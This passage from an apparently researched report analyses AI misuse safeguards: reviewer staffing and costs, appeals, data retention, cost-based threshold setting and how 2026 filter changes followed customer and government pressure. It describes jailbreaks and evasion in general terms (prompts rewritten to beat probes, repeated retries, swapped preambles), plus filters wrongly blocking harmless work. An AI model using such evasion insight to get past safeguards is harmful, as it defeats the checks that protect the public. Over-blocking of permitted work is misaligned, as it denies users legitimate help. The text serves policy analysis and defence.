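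Besides uncertain flags, staff have to review appeals from banned users, and they may have to check the credentials of professionals who apply for verified access. When outside researchers report ways past the safeguards, as Amazon's did in June 2026, staff have to reproduce each one and judge how serious it is. Users also report wrong blocks. When Anthropic made Fable 5's hidden filter visible, it asked users, in a statement that thezvi quotes, to report mistaken fallbacks by clicking thumbs-down or, for API requests, by filing an appeal form.

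Some of the review work comes from a legal duty on US providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 such reports for the first half of 2026. About 84% came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images and leaves little for a reviewer to judge. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images, and those presumably need human review most. According to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child abuse for manual review even when it has promised a customer to store nothing else.

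### How many reviewers a provider needs

The number of reviewers on duty each day follows from a short formula:

reviewers = flags × minutes per case ÷ 60 ÷ productive hours per reviewer

At three minutes each, 51,000 flags take 2,550 hours to review. A reviewer who does six productive hours in an eight-hour shift handles 120 flags, so the provider needs 425 reviewers every day, including weekends. If each works five days a week, the provider has to employ 595, before allowing for holidays and illness.

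The provider could instead have people read a random 1% of flags, which would take five reviewers. This is a reasonable way to measure the classifier, since about 10 of the 510 cases would be real misuse, which would put its precision between 1% and 4%. But it would catch little of the misuse, because nobody would read the other 940 or so harmful requests. Five people also can't cover all the languages that users write in.

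A third option is to have a language model sort the flags first. The self-assessment method described earlier does this by having Claude give each of its own responses a priority score. Suppose the sorting model passes on 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones. People would then read 855 harmful cases and 2,500 harmless ones, which would take 28 reviewers.

| What people read | Cases a day | Reviewers on duty | Harmful cases read, out of 950 | Yearly cost at $12.50 an hour | Yearly cost at $30 an hour |
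|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 51,000 | 425 | 950 | $15.5 million | $37.2 million |
| A random 1% | 510 | 5 | About 10 | $0.2 million | $0.4 million |
| Flags sorted by a model | 3,355 | 28 | 855 | $1.0 million | $2.5 million |

The lower rate, $12.50 an hour, is what OpenAI agreed to pay the outsourcing company Sama for workers in Kenya, according to a January 2023 report in TIME magazine. The workers labelled violent and sexual text to help train a safety filter and took home less than $2 an hour. The $30 rate is an assumed cost, including overheads, for a general moderator in a richer country.

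Even at the lower rate, having people read every flag would cost more than $10 million, which is what a 1% computing overhead costs a provider with a $1 billion inference bill. If the sorting model reads 20,000 tokens and writes 500, it costs about 11 cents per flag at Anthropic's prices for Opus 5, or $2.1 million a year. That is more than the 28 reviewers would cost at $12.50 an hour, but the model and the reviewers together would cost a fifth as much as having people read every flag.

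The table leaves out the consequences of the 95 harmful cases that the sorting model dismisses. A provider can estimate how many harmful cases it misses by having people read a random sample of the dismissed flags. The sample would have to be fairly large because harmful cases would be rare among them.

### General moderators and specialists

Three minutes may be enough to recognise a threat or a stolen card number, but a reviewer without training in biology may not know whether the answer to a question about modifying a virus is standard textbook material or would help build a weapon. If a specialist needs 15 minutes per case and costs $100 an hour, reading all 51,000 flags would take 2,125 specialists and cost about $620 million a year. Few providers could find that many qualified people. Using a model to sort the flags first would reduce this to 140 specialists and about $41 million a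 year.

The provider can reduce the cost further by adding general moderators between the model and the specialists. If the moderators settled 90% of the sorted cases, the remaining 336 would need 14 specialists, at about $4 million a year. This works like a cascade of classifiers and has the same weakness, since a specialist never sees a dangerous request that a moderator mistakes for homework.

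Reviewing whole accounts can also save time. If each flagged account had ten flags, the 51,000 flags would come from 5,100 accounts, and a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each account would finish in a third of the time it would take to review the flags separately. The reviewer would also see whether the user's other questions looked like a student's coursework, provided the provider had kept them.

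### Reviewers' mistakes

Human reviewers face the same base-rate problem as classifiers. If they confirmed as misuse 95% of the harmful cases among the 51,000 flags and 2% of the harmless ones, they would confirm about 900 harmful cases and 1,000 harmless ones, so more than half of the users they judged guilty would have done nothing wrong.

Having a second person review each of the 1,900 confirmed cases would take only 16 more reviewers. It could reduce the wrong confirmations to about 20, but would lose about 45 more of the real cases. A second review works if the two reviewers make their mistakes independently, for instance through tiredness, but much less well if the written policy is unclear, because both may misread it in the same way. If they disagree, the provider needs someone to decide, and two users who asked the same question may still get different verdicts.

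Reviewers are also likely to become less attentive when almost everything they read is harmless. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a target object in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Reading a conversation is a different task, but about one in 54 of the illustrative flags is correct, which is much closer to the second condition. If reviewers also missed 30%, they would overlook 285 harmful cases a day.

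Sorting should help with this, since about a quarter of the sorted cases are harmful. A provider may therefore undervalue a sorting model if it compares the model's cost only with the wages saved.

### Harm to reviewers

A more accurate queue also exposes each reviewer to more harmful material. A person reading 120 cases a day would see about two harmful cases if the flags were unsorted and about 30 if they were sorted. The effect on the reviewer depends on the subject, since 30 descriptions of child abuse could do lasting damage, while 30 requests for help with computer intrusion may be tedious.

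In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said that reviewing content had damaged their mental health. Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI also described lasting distress to TIME, although they were preparing training data, not reviewing live accounts. An automated filter doesn't eliminate this work, because people still have to label examples for it and check its mistakes.

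In its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic states that it hires crowd workers only through companies that share its commitment to fair pay and safe workplaces, and that its contracts include wellness standards. These workers compare answers, evaluate safety and attack the models in tests. The card doesn't give their pay or describe the standards, so their conditions are hard to compare with those at Sama. Shorter shifts, counselling and rotation between subjects would reduce the productive hours in the staffing formula. Reducing them from six to four would raise the number of reviewers needed from 425 to 638.

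### Bans and appeals

Anthropic's transparency reports give some idea of how fast the work can grow.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned on appeal | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

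The table omits the first half of 2025, when Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals (Anthropic, 2025). Bans rose almost eightfold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Appeals rose by about the same factor, but successful appeals rose 25-fold.

If each appeal takes ten minutes, the number of reviewers needed on duty each day rose from about eight to 61. Anthropic doesn't say how long an appeal takes or how much of the work it automates. According to its help page, a banned user has to log in and fill out a form to appeal, and the Safeguards team can then investigate.

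The higher success rate could mean that Anthropic's bans became less accurate, that reviewers became more lenient, or that Anthropic banned more people for reasons that are easier to disprove. Most bans may have little to do with dangerous requests, since Anthropic also closes accounts for breaking its terms of service or for being opened in a country it doesn't serve. Someone wrongly banned over location may be able to prove the mistake with one document, whereas a biologist banned for her questions has to convince a reviewer that they were innocent.

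None of these figures is a false-positive rate. The overturned bans are 0.4% of all bans in the first half of 2026, but only 3.5% of bans led to an appeal. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic would have wrongly banned 1.2 million accounts. The real number is probably well below that, because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal than spammers do. It is also probably above the 42,000 bans that were overturned, because some innocent users will have given up or moved to another company.

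### What large platforms report

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users challenge moderation decisions. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures since the Act began to apply, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. That reversal rate is nearly three times the share of successful appeals at Anthropic in early 2026.

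The comparison doesn't show that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes. The platforms' figure covers posts they deleted or made less visible, as well as accounts they suspended. A moderator can often judge a post by reading it, and other users who saw it may have reported it. A conversation with an AI model is normally private, so nobody else can report it, and the reviewer may need to read hours of it to understand one request. The harm may also come from what the user later does with a correct answer to a technical question.

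The Act also makes the platforms publish more about how they moderate. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* describes a standard template in which platforms give the number of moderators they employ, the number of decisions they automate, the accuracy of their automated tools and the number of successful appeals. If AI companies published the same figures for all their safeguards, outsiders could check a staffing estimate like the one above. The Act currently applies to only part of what they do. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers certain features of Claude.ai, such as web search, where Anthropic and its search provider block the addresses of illegal pages.

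Social media users can take a dispute further, to an independent body certified under the Act. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (Davies, 2026). Its *Transparency Report* (2026) lists the six services it covers, including Facebook and YouTube, and none is an AI chatbot. Outside review would give a wrongly banned Claude user another chance, but would also add to the provider's costs, since staff would have to prepare a file for each dispute.

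### Fable 5's 30-day retention rule

A person can review a conversation only if the provider has stored it. Many businesses had bought access to Claude under zero data retention, under which the provider checks each request and answer and then discards them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it required these customers to accept 30 days of storage to use the model. This changed nothing for people using the ordinary Claude apps, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

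Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) justifies the retention rule mainly by the need for automated analysis across many requests, for example to spot an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. The other use of the stored text is human review. No employee can read the text by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can if an automated system flags it. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic can reportedly keep flagged material for up to two years, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Reportedly Restricts Claude Fable 5 Use Over Anthropic Data Retention Policy*.

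The storage itself costs very little. If each of the illustrative provider's 100 million daily requests contained 20,000 tokens, 30 days of text would fill about 240 terabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing it would cost roughly $5,000 a month, less than two full-time moderators at $30 an hour.

The larger burden falls on customers who have promised their own clients that nobody else will hold their data. A bank or law firm that lets a new company store its data may have to notify every client and change its contracts. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 the day after the launch because of the rule, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), which cites The Verge. Customers who couldn't accept storage could still use older models such as Opus 4.8 on their existing terms, so for them the rule worked like a permanent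 fallback for every request, including harmless ones.

AWS's *Data retention* says that Amazon's Bedrock service keeps Fable conversations within Amazon's own systems for up to 30 days, and that Amazon's staff carry out the human review that Anthropic requires. Anthropic doesn't see the text. If a customer has set its account to keep nothing, Bedrock rejects requests to Fable with an error. Having Amazon do the review helps a company that already trusts Amazon with its data, but not one that has promised to let no outsider read it.

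### Review without the provider's staff

In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a way to look for patterns across conversations without letting its employees read them. The text stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. An automated system analyses the text and sends OpenAI the category and severity of any problem, and OpenAI can use this to decide whether to act against the account. Customers can choose to share the relevant text if they appeal. A wrongly flagged law firm may therefore have to show OpenAI private documents or appeal without its best evidence.

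Two weeks later, Anthropic announced its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which have the customer's own security team review flags. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that each alert in the public beta, which began in November, is a "Safety Case" that contains neither prompts nor responses. An analyst therefore has to find the conversation in the customer's storage to see what happened. This protects the text but probably makes each case take longer than three minutes to review.

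The customer's analyst has some advantages over the provider's. She can ask a colleague why he was testing a password system, and she may already know that the company hired him to do it. But a small firm may have nobody qualified to judge a biology alert. If a company's managers are misusing the model, the alert goes to the people responsible, although Anthropic can still enforce its rules against the account.

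The 30-day rule remains the default for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic offers eligible customers zero retention for their internal business applications while it extends the new system to more of them. Classifiers still check each of these customers' requests as it arrives, but nobody can review the past month's traffic. Anthropic may consider the risk acceptable because it knows who these companies are. Knowing the customer helps less if someone steals a company's login details, a form of misuse that Anthropic says is hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

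## Setting the threshold as a calculation

If a provider can put a price on a wrong block and on a missed attack, it can calculate where to set its classifier's threshold.

### The rule for one request

Suppose a toxicology question has a probability p of being harmful. Blocking it costs C if it was harmless, mostly in lost work for the user. Answering it costs H if it was harmful. The expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × C and the expected cost of answering is p × H, so the provider should block when:

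p > C / (C + H)

With C = $1 and H = $10,000, the cut-off is about 1 in 10,000. A question with a 1 in 2,000 chance of being harmful carries $5 of expected harm, so the provider should block it. At 1 in 50,000, the expected harm is 20 cents, so the provider should answer it.

H is an average over all harmful requests, most of which lead to no damage. If one in a million led to an attack that did $10 billion of damage, and the rest did none, H would be $10,000.

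Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this rule for classifiers in general and notes that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. A filter with low precision is therefore not necessarily too strict. The illustrative filter, with 2% precision, makes about 53 wrong blocks for every correct one. At these prices, it loses $53 of harmless work to prevent $10,000 of harm.

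### The same choice on a curve

A provider can also plot a classifier's detection rate against its false-positive rate and choose a point on the curve. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate, the average cost per request is:

b × (1 − d) × H + (1 − b) × f × C

The table applies this to the illustrative provider, which receives 100 million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful. The detection rates are invented. Costs are in thousands of dollars a day.

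| False-positive rate | Detection rate | C = $1, H = $10,000 | C = $0.10, H = $10,000 | C = $1, H = $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 80% | 2,010 | 2,001 | 30 |
| 0.05% | 95% | 550 | 505 | 55 |
| 0.2% | 97% | 500 | 320 | 203 |
| 0.5% | 98% | 700 | 250 | 502 |
| 1% | 98.4% | 1,160 | 260 | 1,002 |

At the original prices, 0.2% is cheapest. Moving from 0.05% to 0.2% blocks another 150,000 harmless requests, which costs $150,000, and stops 20 more harmful ones, which saves $200,000. Moving from 0.2% to 0.5% would cost another $300,000 and save only $100,000.

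A stricter threshold is worthwhile as long as the curve is steeper than (1 − b)C / bH, which is about 10 here. Each additional 0.1 percentage points of false positives must therefore raise detection by at least one percentage point. If harmful requests were ten times rarer, the same increase would have to raise detection by at least ten points. The rule for a single request needs no separate base rate because p already includes it.

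*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of models that read both text and images, uses the same formula to find how bad a miss must be to justify extra caution. When requests came with an image, Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on borderline but harmless requests rose by 51 percentage points, and the success rate of attacks fell by 18 points. If one borderline request in 1,000 were harmful, H would have to be about 2,800 times C to justify the extra refusals. For GPT-4o mini, the refusal rate rose by 34 points and the attack success rate fell by only 5, so H would have to be about 6,800 times C.

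### Private and social cost

Most people hurt by a cyberattack or a weapon are not the provider's customers or shareholders. If the provider bears only 1% of the harm, its own H is $100 and its cut-off is about 1 in 100, a hundred times laxer than society's. Its cheapest choice, shown in the table's last column, is then a false-positive rate of 0.01%, at which it would miss 200 harmful requests a day instead of 30.

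Banks are in a different position because they are liable for card fraud. In Elkan's example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of its value. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $2,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 3%. If the bank had to cover only 1% of the loss, it should refuse only if the chance were above 60%.

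The provider doesn't bear all of C either, since a blocked vaccine researcher may lose far more than the provider does. The cut-off depends only on the ratio of C to H, so it is still right if the provider bears 1% of each. If the provider bears 10% of C and 1% of H, the cut-off is ten times too lax.

A government can also make a miss expensive for the provider. In June 2026, Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 for almost three weeks after the Amazon report, although Anthropic found that weaker models could produce the same results. Anthropic's losses from that miss were probably much larger than the harm it caused.

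### What fallback changes

Fallback lowers C because the user still gets an answer. If C falls from $1 to 10 cents, the cut-off moves from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. In the table, the false-positive rate with the lowest cost rises from 0.2% to 0.5%, and the provider misses 20 harmful requests a day instead of 30.

This assumes that H stays the same, but it may not. Elkan warns that it is easy to measure costs from different baselines. If C is the difference between a Fable answer and an Opus answer, H must be the difference in harm between the same two. If Opus would help an attacker nearly as much as Fable, the fallback prevents little harm. Anthropic reports in its Fable 5.1 system card that the model performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the classifiers consistently send those tasks to Opus. The safeguards therefore remove only Fable 5.1's advantage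 over Opus 4.8.

C is also an average, and it hardly falls at all for the drug designer in the earlier example.

### Moving the threshold or improving the classifier

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes both kinds of change. Google chose its thresholds using a weighted error measure in which false alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50. Misses had a weight of 1 at first, but Google raised it to 5 because its probes were missing too many attacks.

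| Probe | Weight on misses | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen probe | 1 | 0.21% | 16.7% |
| Chosen probe | 5 | 0.7% | 8.6% |
| Simple linear probe | 5 | 1.05% | 13.7% |

Raising the weight roughly halved the misses and tripled the false alarms. The team also picked the best of 100 training runs under each weighting, so the threshold may not explain the whole change. At the higher weight, the chosen probe made fewer errors of both kinds than the simple linear probe.

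It is harder to say which kind of change Anthropic made to its biology classifier in August. Anthropic says the retrained version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research but gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the 85% fall in fallbacks came with more misses.

### Anthropic's safety margin

A request has to look very clearly safe to pass Anthropic's classifiers. Under the rule, requests in the safety margin have a p well below 50% but still above the cut-off. Anthropic doesn't publish a probability or a weight for either mistake.

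It made the margin for Fable 5 larger than at any earlier launch, and kept a wider margin on Fable 5.1 than on Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks. The rule also gives a wider margin for a more capable model, because greater capability raises H.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which the rule for a single request doesn't account for. Suppose a jailbreak makes a request with a 1 in 100 chance of being harmful look as if it has a 1 in 5,000 chance. A cut-off of 1 in 10,000 would still block it, but a cut-off of 1 in 1,000 wouldn't. Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks are minor because they unlock requests inside the margin but not the dangerous ones beyond it. It says the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this kind.

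### The four cybersecurity categories

When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
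| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic describes the prohibited uses as helping attackers far more than defenders, so H is high and C is low. For penetration testing, H and C are both high, and p depends on who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed to the test.

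Anthropic measures harm against what an attacker could already do. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak scores zero. H can therefore fall even if the model doesn't change.

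The categories also help separate a policy decision from a classifier's mistake. Suppose security staff send 1,000 legitimate requests and Fable blocks 135 of them: 100 penetration tests, 30 scans of public systems and 5 debugging questions. The policy is meant to block the penetration tests, and the scans fall in the safety margin. Only the five blocks on debugging questions are plainly errors, and retraining the classifier on more examples of debugging might fix them. The penetration testers need a different policy or a way to prove who they are.

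*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed way to estimate the two costs. Most of the team work at Irregular, an AI security company. Their experts rate how much of an attack a request would complete, how harmful that attack would be and how much skill the answer contains, which together approximate H. They also rate how much the request would benefit defenders and how often legitimate users make similar requests, which bear on C and p. The experts ignore the user's stated purpose because anyone can invent one. The team found three leading models that refused a request but carried out the same actions when only the preamble was changed.

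The ratings are categories such as "low" and "medium", so an organisation can use them to rank requests but not to calculate a cut-off. Linder and colleagues leave each organisation to set the cut-off according to its tolerance for risk.

### Refusal budgets

In practice, developers often start by choosing the share of ordinary traffic they are willing to refuse. Cunningham and colleagues allowed the classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. With 100,000 conversations, this would put the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score. The team then ran the classifier on attacks and counted how many it caught.

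*AERIC* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful dialogue from a model's activations, states the method as a formula. The developer chooses the threshold that maximises d while keeping f ≤ B, where B is the budget. On one model, Qwen3-8B, the detector caught 77% of harmful answers within 16 tokens with a 5% budget, and 90% with a 10% budget. Those budgets are 50 to 100 times as large as Anthropic's. Raising the budget from 5% to 10% would also not be worthwhile for the illustrative provider, because each extra point of false positives adds only about 2.6 points of detection and the provider needs 10.

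A refusal budget holds only for the traffic on which the developer set it. Anthropic set both its rebuilt 2025 system and its first exchange classifier to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. In production, their refusal rates were 0.073% and 0.038%, respectively.

The detection figure depends just as much on the choice of attacks. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) found that changing the threshold of Jev, a safety filter, made less difference on AdvBench, whose harmful prompts it scored confidently, than on the harder ones in XSTest. A developer who tested only on AdvBench could conclude that the threshold hardly matters.

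Other methods imply how much worse a miss is than a wrong block without stating it. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses the Youden index, which picks the threshold with the largest gap between d and f. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, this treats a miss as about 100,000 times as bad as a wrong block. Google's final weights imply a ratio of about 10,000 at the same base rate. *Beyond Red-Teaming* also tries a threshold low enough to catch all 100 harmful examples in its test set, regardless of how many false positives result. That threshold could still miss up to about 3% of new examples of the same kind.

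### Objections to the calculation

Nobody knows H for a rare catastrophe. Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm, so an average of past cases depends heavily on whether it includes one of the worst. There are no past engineered pandemics from which to estimate H.

But a rough figure for H may be enough. In the table, with C at $1, the best false-positive rate stays between 0.05% and 0.5% for any H from about $270 to $125,000. A large error in H moves the best point fairly little because the curve is very steep at one end and very flat at the other. At higher values of H, the rule leads to much broader blocking. If H is $1 million, the cut-off is one in a million, which is below the illustrative base rate, so the provider should block every request that its classifier can't show to be much safer than average. Anthropic did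 roughly this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic.

The next problem is that classifier scores usually aren't real probabilities. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, found that ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 achieved their best F1 scores at a threshold near 0.1, although developers commonly use 0.5. Developers also tend to train classifiers on a far higher share of harmful examples than real traffic contains, which Elkan shows how to correct for. If half the training examples were harmful, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the request is harmful. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the same score means a probability of about 1 in 11,000, which is just below the cut-off in the original example.

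The correction works only if harmful requests in real traffic resemble those in training. A provider can do without it, because a classifier may rank requests well even when its probabilities are wrong. In such cases Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment, and a refusal budget is one way to do that. The provider then has to keep checking the threshold. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), thresholds set for 5% false positives on training images produced about 6% on new ones.

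Attackers also change their requests once they learn what gets blocked. Google's chosen probe missed 8.6% of ordinary short attacks but 42% of those that another model had rewritten to avoid detection. Attackers can retry, too. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once in 20 attempts.

The provider should therefore draw its curve from attacks by people or programs trying to beat the current system, and redraw it as the attackers improve. The resulting curve doesn't always favour a stricter threshold. If skilled attackers get through at either setting, the stricter one mostly blocks harmless users, and the money would be better spent on improving the classifier or closing accounts that keep triggering flags.

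The objection to refusal budgets is that they put commercial concerns before public protection. A provider first decides how many refusals its customers will tolerate, then sets the threshold to match, whether the classifier catches 99% of attacks at that threshold or 40%.

A budget is still useful for comparing classifiers, because it holds one error rate fixed. A provider can also work out what its budget implies about H. If the illustrative provider stayed at 0.05% because customers wouldn't accept 0.2%, it would be declining to spend $150,000 a day to stop 20 more harmful requests, or $7,500 for each. That would make sense only if its managers believed H was below $7,500. If they don't, they can raise the budget, make wrong blocks cheaper through fallback, or hold the model back until the classifier improves. Outsiders can't check this reasoning at Anthropic or Google, because neither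 has published the value it puts on a miss.

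## How customers, rivals and governments moved the thresholds

Many people worry that commercial AI providers will weaken their safeguards under market pressure, as customers complain about blocked work and rivals block less. Anthropic changed its filters often enough in 2026 to provide a test of this. It made them stricter in the spring and early summer and looser from August. In November, it paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its misuse filters improve.

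| Date in 2026 | What changed | Likely source of pressure | Main figure available |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Opus 4.7 came out with an updated classifier | Concern about misuse | Over 30 complaints on GitHub that month |
| 9 June | Fable 5 came out with almost all biology blocked | Anthropic's wish to launch soon | Safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned with a stricter cybersecurity classifier | A US export-control order | One technique blocked in over 99% of cases |
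| 7 August | Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier | Frustrated users | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Fable 5.1 could search source code for vulnerabilities | Frustrated users and stronger rivals | 60% fewer interventions per session |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced the release pause | Critics of its safety record | – |

### Complaints about Claude Opus 4.7

Soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in mid-April, developers complained that its updated classifier was blocking harmless work. Claude Code users filed more than 30 such complaints on GitHub that month, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises an article in The Register. Complaints had been rising since October 2025.

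Chance alone is unlikely to explain so many complaints. If five a month were normal, 30 would almost never occur by chance. But the count doesn't show what share of users the classifier wrongly blocked, because most people who run into a fault don't report it. Suppose Claude Code had a million users. Thirty reports would mean 300 people were wrongly blocked (0.03% of users) if one in ten of them filed a report, or 30,000 (3%) if only one in 1,000 did.

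Users may also have become more willing to complain. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) describes weeks of complaints before the release that the previous model, Opus 4.6, had quietly got worse, including a widely shared GitHub post by a senior director at the chipmaker AMD. People who were already annoyed probably reported blocks they would otherwise have ignored. The monthly count also includes two weeks before Opus 4.7 came out and leaves out complaints made outside GitHub.

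The details of the complaints are more informative than their number. Some users reported that Claude refused prompts in Russian, perhaps because Anthropic had trained the classifier on too little harmless Russian text. Others had an exemption for approved cybersecurity work, but the API failed to recognise it. That looks like a software fault, which no threshold would fix. The classifier also flagged teaching material on cybersecurity and computational work on the structure of biological molecules. A higher threshold might help with those, since they resemble what the classifier is meant to block.

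On the forum of Cursor, a coding tool that offers Claude among other models, a developer wrote in the thread *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy* that every action in an internal software project now produced a block. The same project had run on Opus 4.6 for weeks without trouble. Others in the thread avoided the problem by going back to Opus 4.6 or using Claude Sonnet. Those are also Anthropic models, so the company kept these customers and may have lost very little revenue.

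One person in the thread predicted that Anthropic's restrictions would only tighten as its models improved. The restrictions tightened at the next big launch, less than two months later.

### Broad filters as the quick way to launch Fable 5

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than any earlier model, so the complaints in April evidently hadn't persuaded it to loosen its filters. Commercial pressure instead made the filters broader at launch. Anthropic explained in August that holding the model back until the safeguards were much better would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

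A precise classifier takes longer to build than a crude one. Its developers have to write rules that separate vaccine research from weapons research, even though both may involve growing the same pathogen. They then have to prepare examples of each and test the result. A classifier that blocks nearly all biology takes much less work. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on cybersecurity safeguards, so people who could build classifiers were probably scarce.

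The more precise biology classifier arrived on 7 August, 59 days after the launch, so waiting for it might have delayed the launch by about two months. In the meantime, programmers and lawyers could use Fable 5 whenever it was available, while biologists mostly got answers from a weaker model. Biologists would have had only the weaker model if Anthropic had waited, so launching with the broad filter left almost nobody worse off than a delay would have. The case for the broad filter is weaker if Anthropic could have had the better classifier ready in June by starting on it earlier.

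The blocks also made it harder for buyers to compare Fable 5 with rival models. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* charts a fallback rate of 100% for ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, so the score measured Opus 4.8's performance rather than Fable 5's. A company that believes it has the best model on the market has a good reason to narrow a filter that prevents buyers from seeing how well that model performs.

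### The export-control order

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government had learned of the Amazon report, in which Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, complaining that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. It also argued that recalling a model over such a narrow bypass would essentially halt all new releases if regulators treated every company this way.

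Further testing strengthened Anthropic's case. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Opus 4.8 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model that Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report, but other companies can check its claims about their models.

Anthropic also cited its customers' complaints in its defence, writing that its safeguards were "so strong that many users have complained that they are overly broad". Such complaints can push a provider to loosen a filter, but they can also help it persuade a government that the filter works.

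Even so, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

By the cost calculation in the previous section, the new classifier does not seem worth using. Blocking help that Haiku 4.5 can give prevents almost no harm, so even a modest number of false alarms would outweigh the benefit. It was still worthwhile for Anthropic if it helped to end the suspension. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the company's revenue for April to June as $11.6 billion, or about $127 million a day. Losing 1% of that for 19 days would have cost about $24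 million. The actual loss could have been smaller, because customers could use Opus 4.8 instead, or much larger if some of them stopped trusting Anthropic to keep its models available.

The new classifier flagged more of users' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more. Even a small increase could matter to people who use agents. If the classifier wrongly flagged one more call in 10,000, and its errors were independent, about 2% of 200-call sessions would have at least one extra false alarm.

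The episode also gave the government a larger role in later launches. Anthropic promised to let officials test its most capable models and their safeguards before release. It also opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform where researchers submit security flaws, and began setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

The jailbreak scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others could make a similar suspension less likely. It has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon finding would score near zero on the first criterion and low on the second, so an official using the scale would have had less reason to act. But governments would then be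 judging models from Anthropic and its partners by a standard those companies helped write.

### Looser filters in August and September

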